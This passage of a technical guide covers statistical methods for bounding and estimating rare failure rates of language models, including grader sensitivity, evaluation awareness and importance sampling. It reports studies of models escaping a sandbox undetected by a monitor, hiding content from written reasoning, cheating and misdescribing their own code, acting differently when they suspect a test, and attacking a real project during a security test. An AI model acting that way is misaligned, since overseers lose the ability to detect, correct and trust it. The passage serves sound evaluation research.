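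In the larger study's three-sample test, the average failure rate was 14.4%, yet 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. If every pair had the same failure rate, only 63% would have had none. Fitting a beta distribution to the average failure rate and the share of pairs without failures gives a ρ of about 0.8. At that value, 100 repeats of a prompt count as little more than one independent sample, and the smaller study's 9,000 samples per model at temperature 0 count as about 110.

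For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the deeper test than with three samples per prompt, because some prompts fail only occasionally. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing understates the risk. That is true of individual prompts that happen to pass, but the expected average failure rate is the same with three repeats as with a hundred.

The smaller study's main comparison does not avoid this problem. In the three-sample test, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989, while the 100-sample test found failure rates of 19.5% for Gemma and 7.8% for GPT-OSS. Applying the study's scoring rules to the labels from the 100-sample test gives scores of only about 0.88 and 0.92. Most of the apparent gap between the two tests must therefore come from something other than the number of repeats.

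Broadwater's schedule also takes the most repeats at temperature 0, where replies to the same prompt should differ least. Broadwater expected failures to be rarer there, but for measuring an average rate, the money would be better spent on new prompts. According to the smaller study, temporary conditions on a provider's servers can also make repeated replies resemble each other, which makes the calculated uncertainty too small.

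### Failures that the grader misses

A grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. If the failure rate is p, the grader flags a real failure in a given sample with probability p × s. A clean result puts the upper bound on that product at 3/n, so

p ≤ 3/(ns)

With a sensitivity of 80%, 3,000 clean samples rule out a failure rate of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000.

A tester can measure the grader's sensitivity by mixing known failures into the samples and counting how many it catches. If it catches 45 of 50, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% lower bound is 80%, and it is more cautious to use the lower bound in the formula. The bounds on sensitivity and on the failure rate each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90% rather than 95%.

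Known failures for tuning a grader are often hard to find. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research while working as research assistants. They confirmed no instances of sabotage, so they had no real examples to use and relied on people reading transcripts. A tester can write artificial failures, but these may be easier to spot than real ones.

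Graders can do much worse when a model tries to avoid them. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, describes a test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. A monitoring program checked their actions but not their written reasoning. With the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor's sensitivity to these attempts was therefore at most 55%. It caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, so one sensitivity figure may not apply to every way a model can fail.

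Asking the same grader to rate an answer again adds little information, because a grader that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates the effective sample size of repeated ratings by model graders that judge whether an answer is correct. Ten ratings of the same answer by the same grader were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

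The definition of a failure can matter as much as the grader's accuracy. Broadwater's smaller study compared Gemma with GPT-OSS under three definitions. Gemma's failure rate was 4.3 times that of GPT-OSS when only harmful replies counted as failures. The ratio rose to 11.4 when replies that didn't clearly refuse a harmful request also counted, and fell to 2.5 when gibberish counted as well. A tester who picks the definition after seeing the results can make the difference look large or small.

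### False alarms and two-stage grading

For very rare failures, false alarms are often a bigger problem than misses. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless sample in 1,000, and the true failure rate is one in a million. A million samples will produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure, so almost everything the grader flags is harmless, even though it grades about 99.9% of samples correctly.

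A person or an automated check has to review the flagged samples, because subtracting the expected number of false alarms is not enough. Even if the tester knew the false-alarm rate exactly, the count would vary by about 32 either way from one test to the next, which would hide one extra flag.

In two-stage grading, a cheap program or model checks every sample, and a more careful grader checks only the samples that the first one flags. The tester should set the first stage to flag anything doubtful, since the second grader doesn't check unflagged samples. A clean result means that the second grader found no real failures among the flagged samples.

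Reviewing flags by hand can take a lot of time. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean samples, which would produce 3,000 flags at the same false-alarm rate. At five minutes each, one person would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. If the flags were long agent transcripts that each took an hour to read, the work would take more than a year and a half. A stronger model could review the flags first. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms, people would have 150 left to read, but any real failures it dismissed would lower the overall sensitivity. If each stage catches 90% of the real failures that reach it, the two together catch 81%.

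*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) explains how to calculate the number of human reviews a study needs when it also uses a model grader. Even a grader that agrees only modestly with people can reduce that number. According to the paper, a study will be less precise than planned if its pilot overstates this agreement.

Anthropic used a two-stage search after its models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that an earlier search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including one with a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At five minutes per transcript, people would have needed nearly 400 working years to read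 the flagged transcripts.

The two stages found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but four out of four is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%. Anthropic also designed the scan after learning of the four incidents, which made them easier to find than unknown ones.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Souly and colleagues read a subset of the transcripts that their grader had flagged for sabotage and found only false alarms. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that graders had marked as cheating and at first taking the flags for grader errors, because Claude Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code. A reviewer who expects false alarms may dismiss a real failure, so testers should put at least some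 known failures through the whole process, including human review.

### Test prompts and real use

A bound on the failure rate applies only to the kind of prompts the tester sampled. Outside testers rarely have a developer's records of real conversations, so they use public test sets, write their own prompts or have a model generate them. Suppose a set of test prompts fairly represents 90% of real use and contains nothing like the other 10%. Even a million samples without a failure would be compatible with an overall failure rate of 10%, because the model could fail every time on the prompts the test set left out.

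A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In Souly and colleagues' sabotage tests of models from 2025, a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases with reasoning turned on, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. The tests were different, so the figures do not measure a trend exactly.

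A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read the model's internal computations. In 43% of transcripts, the audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much these choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

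The evidence on direction is mixed. peralice ran Fable 5.2 in one environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, so a test would overstate their failure rate. Merely telling the agents about the test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This may explain peralice's result,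 since the added line also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

More samples reduce random error, but they do not remove a difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 samples in real use but never when it suspects a test. If it always suspects a test, a million samples without a failure will give an upper bound of 3 in a million, and the real failure rate will be more than 300 times higher. If it does not suspect a test in a share u of n samples, only those samples count, and the bound becomes 3/(nu). With u at 4%, 3,000 samples without a failure count as 120, and the bound is 2.5%.

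Even that calculation may be too generous, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to detect awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

More realistic tests help. Souly and colleagues imitated Anthropic's coding tool, and on ordinary coding tasks the best model could tell the imitation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models still recognised the sabotage tests, partly because the tasks were unusual. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion matters less if the same tasks also come up in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there.

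A failure in a test remains important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test. In replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers count such behaviour as a sign of misalignment. If a model believes it is being tested, that therefore weakens a result with no failures far more than it weakens a failure.

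### Versions and settings that change during a test

A large test can take weeks, and the developer may update the model before it ends. Suppose a test collects 3,000 samples with no failures, the first 2,000 from one version and the last 1,000 from its successor. The bound of 1 in 1,000 then applies only to an average of the two versions' failure rates, weighted two to one toward the old version. The bound for the old version alone is 1 in 667, and for the new one, which customers now use, it is 1 in 333.

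Souly and colleagues used the released version of Opus 4.5 for one set of comparisons because the pre-release version was unavailable, and they marked the result. They expected the substitution to make little difference because the two versions had behaved very similarly on related measures. A tester who lacks such evidence should give separate counts for each version.

Settings can matter as much as versions. In Broadwater's work, Gemma's failure rate on an initial set of prompts rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main test, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. So a tester can't assume a high temperature is the cautious choice, and should use the setting people use in practice.

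A model can change during a test without the tester noticing. A general model name may point to a new version after an update, while a dated name, such as the gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 that Broadwater used as a grader, identifies a particular release. Providers can also change default settings, and some send certain requests to a different model. The tester should save the model name returned with every reply and set every option explicitly. It also helps to run a fixed group of prompts with known, fairly common failures at the start, middle and end of the test. A clear shift in their failure rate suggests something has changed, although a stable rate can't prove that the rare failures have stayed the same.

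### What the test record must state

A reader can check a bound only if the tester publishes the details behind it.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Version | Exact model name, dates of the test, and separate counts if the version changed |
| Settings | Temperature and other sampling options, system prompt, tools, reasoning mode, length limits and safeguards |
| Prompts | Where they came from, how the tester chose them, which use they represent, and which share a template or scenario |
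| Counts | Number of distinct prompts, repeats of each, and failures for each prompt |
| Lost samples | Number of blocked requests, errors and replies from other models, and how the tester counted them |
| Failure | The definition, fixed before the test, and whether a retried or branching conversation counts once or several times |
| Grader | Its version and instructions, known failures caught and missed, flags raised, and flags that people reviewed |
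| Awareness of the test | How often the model mentioned a possible test, and any comparison with real use |
| Stopping rule | The planned number of samples, any planned extensions, and the reason the test ended |

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from a stated pool and plans to send each one once. The provider blocks 40 requests, which the tester excludes because the question is how the model itself behaves. The grader flags four of the other 2,960 replies, and human reviewers find all four harmless. In a separate check, the grader and reviewers together catch 45 of 50 known failures, which gives a lower bound of 80% on their sensitivity. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(2,960 × 0.8), or about 1 in 790, with at least 90% confidence. This bound applies to unblocked prompts from that pool, with the model version and settings tested. It extends to real use only if the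 model behaves there as it did in the test.

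## Estimating a rare failure rate with fewer queries

With random sampling, measuring a very low failure rate takes even more samples than ruling it out. Ten failures are enough to estimate a rate to within about a third, but if the rate is one in a million, seeing ten failures takes about ten million samples. Nearly all of those samples are harmless and add very little information.

Researchers in physics, finance and manufacturing have long reduced the number of samples they need by sampling more heavily where failures are more likely, then correcting the estimate for that bias. Wu and Hilton brought this approach to language models in 2025, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Other groups have since reported cutting the number of samples by a factor of ten, a hundred or more. Many of their methods need access that outside testers don't have,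 and the largest reductions come from narrow cases.

### Sampling where failures are likelier

The standard technique is importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of sample x under the distribution that the claim is about, and let h(x) be 1 if the sample is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Instead of sampling from P, the tester samples from another distribution, Q, under which failures are more common. Statisticians call Q the proposal. The failure rate p is

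p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · h(x)

The second sum multiplies and divides each term by Q(x), which doesn't change its value as long as Q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can occur. This makes it an average over samples from Q, so the tester can draw n samples from Q, give each failure the weight P(x)/Q(x), add up the weights and divide by n. For example, a failure that Q makes 500 times more likely counts as 1/500 of a failure.

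Suppose one prompt in 1,000 in a pool is about chemistry. The model fails on 1% of samples from chemistry prompts and never on the others, so its failure rate over the pool is 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about a million samples to produce ten failures. If the tester instead takes half the samples from chemistry prompts, about ten failures should turn up in 2,000 samples, which is 500 times fewer. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 10 × 0.002 / 2,000, which is again 1 in 100,000.

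Now suppose the model also fails on the other prompts, once in 100,000 samples. There are so many of these prompts that they double the true failure rate, to about 2 in 100,000. The tester still takes only 1,000 samples from them, so in 99 tests out of 100 none of these samples fails. The estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate, and the tester has no sign that it is too low. In the remaining test, one sample fails. That failure has a weight of about 2, which raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, 50 times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many such tests is correct, but a single test almost never gives the correct figure.

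With these extra failures, the variance of the estimate is no lower than with ordinary sampling. Sampling chemistry prompts even more heavily makes it much higher. If they make up 99.9% of samples, each failure on any other prompt has a weight of 999, and the variance is about 500 times that of ordinary sampling. Even the best split, with about 3% of samples on chemistry, would reduce the number of samples needed by just under half. Importance sampling therefore saves many samples only when failures are concentrated in a small region that the tester knows or can find.

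A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share λ of the samples from the original distribution P. Q(x) is then at least λP(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. With a 10% share, no failure can have a weight above 10.

To calculate the weights, the tester has to know P(x)/Q(x). This is easy when the tester changes only which prompts to send, because the tester chose both distributions. If the tester changes how the model produces its replies, the tester needs the probability that the original model assigns to every token of a reply. Some interfaces provide these probabilities as logarithms, called log-probabilities, and others don't provide them.

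### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed request. They adjust the model's internal computations to make a range of versions that refuse less often, from nearly original to much less safe, and use a tenth of the requests to choose the version that should give the steadiest estimates. They then draw replies from that version, have a grader mark the harmful ones, and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it.

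The altered model must stay close to the original because the weight of a reply is a product over all its tokens. If the altered model makes each of 200 tokens only 5% more likely than the original does, it makes the whole reply about 17,000 times more likely. Angell and colleagues limit this difference by blending the two models' probabilities and letting the original model finish replies that the altered one has started.

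They tested the method on the same 313 harmful requests and five open models as in their repeated-sampling experiment, using that experiment's 10,000 ordinary replies per request as the baseline. The new estimates generally matched the baseline with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing a failure at that rate. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, two faults that harmless questions can bring out, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

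The comparison leaves out every request for which the baseline had no failures, including most of those sent to Olmo-3-7B. It therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the method is for probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, although the method does produce such estimates. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it estimated 5 in a trillion, which a baseline of 10,000 replies can't distinguish from one in a million.

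An ordinary customer can't run this test on a closed model, because altering the model requires its weights and weighting the replies requires the original model's token probabilities. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions of the test might need only an interface that lets the tester write the start of a reply and see the token probabilities, but their study doesn't include one.

Their method also needs some harmful replies to tune the altered model, and these are hard to get when failures are very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by training a copy of the model with a smoother signal that rises as replies get closer to the failure. Training can make the copy concentrate on the few ways of failing that are easiest to find. If the copy rarely produces the original model's other failures, those failures have enormous weights when they do appear, like those on the neglected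 prompts in the chemistry example. Yang and colleagues monitor the weights during training and pull the copy back towards the original when a few samples start to dominate. This method also requires access to the model's parameters.

A third approach leaves the model unchanged. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses many replies partway through, groups them by how likely they seem to end in a failure, and spends more of the remaining samples on the groups that seem more likely to fail. Suppose that 100 partial replies each have a weight of 0.01, and that 98 look like refusals and two look like the start of an answer. The program samples 50 continuations from each group, so each refusal now has a weight of 0.98/50 and each possible answer a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If five of the possible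 answers are harmful, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program groups the replies, although bad grouping makes it noisier. The same samples remain valid if the tester later changes the definition of a failure. They group replies using the model's internal representations, which a customer can't see. A customer could in principle group partial replies by their text alone, if the provider's interface can continue a reply from a given point.

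### Learning which prompts fail

A tester who changes the prompts instead of the model doesn't need the model's probabilities. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to measure how often models get easy arithmetic wrong. They took nine school mathematics problems, replaced names and numbers with blanks, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. To filter out random slips, they asked for several replies to each version and counted a failure only when the majority answer was wrong.

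They search for failures with the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the proposal in rounds:

1. Give all the values for each blank the same probability, draw between 500 and 100,000 versions, and record which ones fail.
2. For each blank, calculate how often each value appears among the failures, using the importance weights.
3. Move the probability of each value a tenth of the way towards that share.
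4. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix in 10% to 50% of the original distribution and compute the weighted estimate.

Suppose a number appears in 2% of all versions but in 81% of the failures. Its probability would rise to about 10% after the first round and about 53% after the tenth. Real failures were often this concentrated. On one template, 81% of the failures of Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. On another template, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

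The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the template with the area of 35, when Kim and colleagues took a majority of 16 replies. With a majority of four, the saving on the same template was only 1.06-fold. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with results reported for the largest number of votes, the median saving was about 4.6-fold with a 10% share of original samples. One combination showed no saving. Kim and colleagues expect the method to help less with single replies, which are what most users get, because random errors don't cluster around particular prompts.

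These savings are also somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues calculated them for the round size that turned out best, which a tester wouldn't know beforehand. They also simulated the tests by drawing from replies they had already collected for every version, 32 for each in Gemini's case.

Even so, a customer with black-box access can run the method, since it needs only prompts, replies and a grader. Applying it to harmful behaviour would require templates for harmful requests, perhaps with blanks for the subject, the wording and the user's stated purpose. The resulting failure rate would apply to those templates, not to real use. Grading would also be harder than for arithmetic, where a program can check the answers perfectly. If a harm grader makes mistakes, the search will concentrate on prompts whose harmless replies are marked as harmful as readily as on prompts that make the model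 fail. The tester therefore has to review the flagged samples during the search as well as at the end.

The search also makes no progress until it finds a failure, because a round without one leaves the probabilities unchanged. At a failure rate of one in a million, ten rounds of 10,000 samples have about a 10% chance of finding any. If they find none, the tester has drawn 100,000 ordinary samples without a failure, and the usual upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate applies.

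### Moving towards severe behaviour in stages

A staged simulation can make progress before any sample fails, provided some samples come closer to failing than others. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 might consist of four steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10, and a few hundred samples are enough to measure each step.

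*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to far too long replies, which waste computing power. Its program, RareTrap, turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt using a small open model's vocabulary. It then sends the prompt to the model under test and measures the length of the reply.

In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, a reply counted as a failure if it reached 20,000 tokens. Of the first 1,000 replies, the longest tenth had at least 878 tokens. RareTrap made small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts and accepted a change only if the new reply still had at least 878 tokens. After 900 more replies it had a second set of 1,000 samples, all above that length. The longest tenth of this set reached 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next reached 8,118. In the fourth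 set, about 335 of the 1,000 samples reached 20,000. The estimated failure rate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. The whole test took 3,700 samples. The table gives the results for both closed models, with a last column that shows how many failures the same number of ordinary samples would produce on average at the estimated rate.

| Model and reasoning effort | Length that counts as a failure | Samples used | Estimated failure rate | Failures expected from ordinary sampling |
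|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1,900 | 1 in 76 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 3,700 | 1 in 3,000 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 3,700 | 1 in 4,300 | 0.9 |

The stages helped with Sonnet, because one or two failures would have given only a very rough estimate. They were hardly necessary for GPT-5.4, since 25 failures are already enough to estimate a rate to within about 20%. Eshra and colleagues also say that RareTrap can work with as few as 200 samples, but that figure comes from open models that failed on at least a tenth of the prompts, where the program stops after 200 ordinary samples and never uses the stages.

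The method needs only prompts and replies, so any customer could run it as Eshra and colleagues did on both closed models, through Amazon's cloud service. But the failure rate refers to prompts that the program generates itself, which are strings of tokens chosen using random numbers, and few people would type anything like them. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some results by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the estimated rate fell from 54.5% to 0.93%.

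A safety filter also affected the measurement by blocking 73% of the initial prompts for Sonnet. If a blocked prompt can never count as a failure, the failure rate among the unblocked initial prompts is almost four times the rate among all initial prompts. By the fourth set, the share blocked had fallen to about 30%, because prompts that passed the filter could get longer replies.

Staged simulation suits reply length because length increases gradually. Harmful content is harder to score. The grader that Angell and colleagues used for harmful requests has only five scores, and most replies from a well-trained model would get the lowest, zero. If more than 90% of replies score zero, the cut-off for the top tenth is also zero, and the first stage excludes nothing. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that tied scores can bias their estimates. A tester would need a finer score that shows how close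 a harmless reply came to being harmful. Such a score may not exist for sudden failures, such as an agent deleting a database after a series of normal steps.

Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against ordinary sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from ordinary sampling. The researchers don't claim the estimates are accurate for failures much rarer than those in the comparison.

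### Predicting how many samples come before a failure

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) ask how many times someone can send a prompt before getting an unsafe reply. They treat this as a survival problem, like predicting how long patients will live when some are still alive at the end of a study. A prompt that has produced 500 safe replies is like a surviving patient, because its first failure comes sometime after the 500th reply.

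The researchers first sample many replies to each prompt in a large training set, then train a program to predict from a prompt's text how many safe replies it will get. Because these predictions may be wrong, the researchers calibrate them on a separate set of prompts. Before sampling, they give each calibration prompt a chance of selection that depends on how many replies it is likely to need. They sample only the selected prompts, stopping when a prompt fails or reaches its predicted limit. A prompt with a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times in the results, which corrects for the uneven selection as an importance weight does. They then adjust how cautious the predictions are until about 10% of prompts fail before reaching their predicted number of replies.

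The result is a conformal bound. Its guarantee comes from checking predictions against held-out data, so it holds even if the prediction program is poor. For a new prompt from the same source, the first unsafe reply has about a 90% chance of coming at or after the bound. The guarantee doesn't require a prompt's replies to be independent of each other, so it can also cover an attacker who adapts to earlier replies, if the held-out data include such attacks.

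Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 half-finished sentences. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B completed them, and a program scored the replies for toxic language. The calibrated bounds came close to the 90% target at every sampling budget. The uncalibrated bounds were lower than necessary, and a simpler way of allocating the samples gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

The guarantee is an average over prompts, which limits its use for rare failures. If 5% of prompts fail every time, a bound of 1,000 safe replies for every prompt would still meet the 90% target, although the overall failure rate would be at least 5%. The guarantee also doesn't hold for a group of prompts the tester picks because their bounds are high. A stricter target would help, but the formal guarantee also includes a margin for the limited number of calibration prompts. With the roughly 20,000 in this experiment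 and a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration set, the margin is at least three percentage points. By the same formula, reducing it to a tenth of a percentage point would take at least 21 million calibration prompts.

The method works with black-box access, but it needs many queries. The experiment used about 30 million replies, 25 million of them to train the prediction program. Ordinary sampling could measure a failure rate of one in a million with 10 million replies. The method makes more sense for a service that has to judge many new prompts, because the trained program can give a bound for each one without sampling the model again.

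### Proving that a failure is possible

Some failures are so rare that a tester may only want to show that they can happen at all. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by searching a tree of all the possible replies to one prompt, which branches at every token. The program follows the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds the probability of each harmful reply it finds to a running total. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, so it is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm, as long as the grader is right.

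In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. A search that generated 1,000 tokens found that the probability of a harmful reply was at least about 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful replies, so it showed only that the probability was between zero and about 5%. The grader only checked whether a reply contained any of three chemical names, and some of the replies it counted as harmful were general descriptions with little practical use.

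The search uses the model's token probabilities and internal activations, so it is not a black-box method. But the activations only guide the search, and the bound is valid even if they guide it badly. A customer could therefore run a cruder version without activations, using an interface that reveals token probabilities and can continue a partial reply.

A lower bound can show that a failure is possible, but not that it is rare. The bound can also be too small to matter in practice. One of the bounds for Phi-4 was about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, and at that probability no service would ever produce the reply by chance. If the search finds nothing, the bound is zero, which holds for any model and so gives no information.

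### When a search finds nothing

In any targeted search, a tester may find no failures because they are rare or because the tester looked in the wrong places. Unlike a clean result from ordinary sampling, a clean result from a targeted search therefore sets no upper bound on the failure rate unless the tester knows how likely the search was to find a failure.

Part of the answer is to keep drawing some samples from the original distribution. If these are a share λ of the total, the failure rate under the proposal is at least λ times the true rate p. After n samples with no failures, the upper bound on p is therefore

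p ≤ 3 / (λn)

With 10,000 samples, 10% of them ordinary, this gives a guaranteed bound of 3 in 1,000. The 1,000 ordinary samples alone would give the same bound, so the other 9,000 do not lower it.

To use those 9,000 samples as evidence, the tester has to measure the power of the search, the probability that it finds a failure of a given kind and rarity. One way is to plant failures in a copy of the model, for example by training it to misbehave on certain prompts at a known rate. Someone who doesn't know where the failures are then runs the search. If the search finds all 20 of 20 planted failures, the 95% lower bound on its power is 86%. At that power, a later search that finds nothing would cut the odds that the model has such a failure by a factor of about seven.

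This factor applies only to failures like the planted ones. Searching over prompts doesn't help if every prompt triggers the failure with the same small probability, and sampling from an altered model can't reveal a failure that depends on a prompt the tester never sends. Planted failures should therefore include both kinds, and some should appear abruptly, without milder behaviour that could guide a staged search.

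Yang and colleagues ran a related check using more than 300 rare events, such as the appearance of a particular token, instead of planted failures. They could estimate the probabilities of these events independently, and some were as rare as one in a billion. For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included in the comparison. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That margin is wide, but ordinary sampling would almost certainly have found nothing with so few samples.

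Yang and colleagues also ran the search method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which makes small changes to replies and keeps those that score closer to the target. It found none of the events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even though they knew these events could occur. A tester without that knowledge could easily have taken the result as evidence of safety.

Checks like this take so many samples that Yang and colleagues used only small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. A customer also can't plant a failure in a closed model's weights, but could test a black-box search by placing a short program between the search and the API. For prompts with a secret combination of features, the program would replace some of the model's replies with marked failures, at a rate a colleague had chosen. The tester could then see how often the search finds failures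 of that rarity within the query budget. Whether it would find the model's own failures as often depends on how closely the planted ones resemble them.

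## Forecasting deployment failures from a small test

Even a test with no failures can indicate how close the model came to failing. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such near misses in tests of a few hundred or a thousand prompts to forecast how a model would behave on up to a thousand times as many. Their estimate depends on assumptions about untested prompts, so it isn't an upper bound like the one a clean random sample gives.

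### What the method forecasts

The method starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour when sampled once. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 samples and one that fails once in a trillion will probably both look safe after one reply, but the first is much closer to causing harm. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast three quantities for a service that will receive n prompts:

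- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts. If it is close to 1, some user has a prompt that works nearly every time.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of the n prompts once.

To forecast any of these, the tester needs to know how high the top elicitation probabilities will go. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 prompts gives a rough estimate of Q(1,000) but is too small to measure Q(100,000) directly.

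### Why the top scores fall on a line

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.53 for 1%, 0.37 for 50% and 4.60 for 99%. Any score, however high, converts back to a probability below 1, so an extrapolation can't produce an impossible answer.

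The next step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three patterns once it has been suitably rescaled. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that the maximum exceeds x is

1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β)

and μ and β are constants. For large x, ε is tiny and the whole expression is nearly equal to ε, whose logarithm is −(x − μ)/β. This is a straight line in x. The share of single prompts that score above a high level has the same shape. If S(ψ) is that share, then

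log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. By definition, one prompt in n scores above Q(n), here measured as a score, so S is 1/n at that point. This gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues print this last formula with the opposite sign for b, which appears to be a slip. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives it in the form above.

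The theory doesn't guarantee that a model's scores follow the Gumbel pattern rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel pattern by analogy with training. A language model's average error falls as a power of the computing used to train it, and trying more prompts to find the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is fairly loose, and the forecasts' accuracy is better evidence.

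### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a tester measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 prompts and keeps the ten highest. The last column is the logarithm of i/1,001, where i is the prompt's rank and i/1,001 is a standard estimate of the share of all prompts that score at least as high.

| Rank i | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | log(i/1,001) |
|---|---|---|---|
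| 1 | 1.00% | −1.527 | −6.909 |
| 2 | 0.50% | −1.667 | −6.216 |
| 3 | 0.30% | −1.759 | −5.810 |
| 4 | 0.20% | −1.827 | −5.522 |
| 5 | 0.14% | −1.883 | −5.299 |
| 6 | 0.11% | −1.919 | −5.117 |
| 7 | 0.09% | −1.948 | −4.963 |
| 8 | 0.07% | −1.983 | −4.829 |
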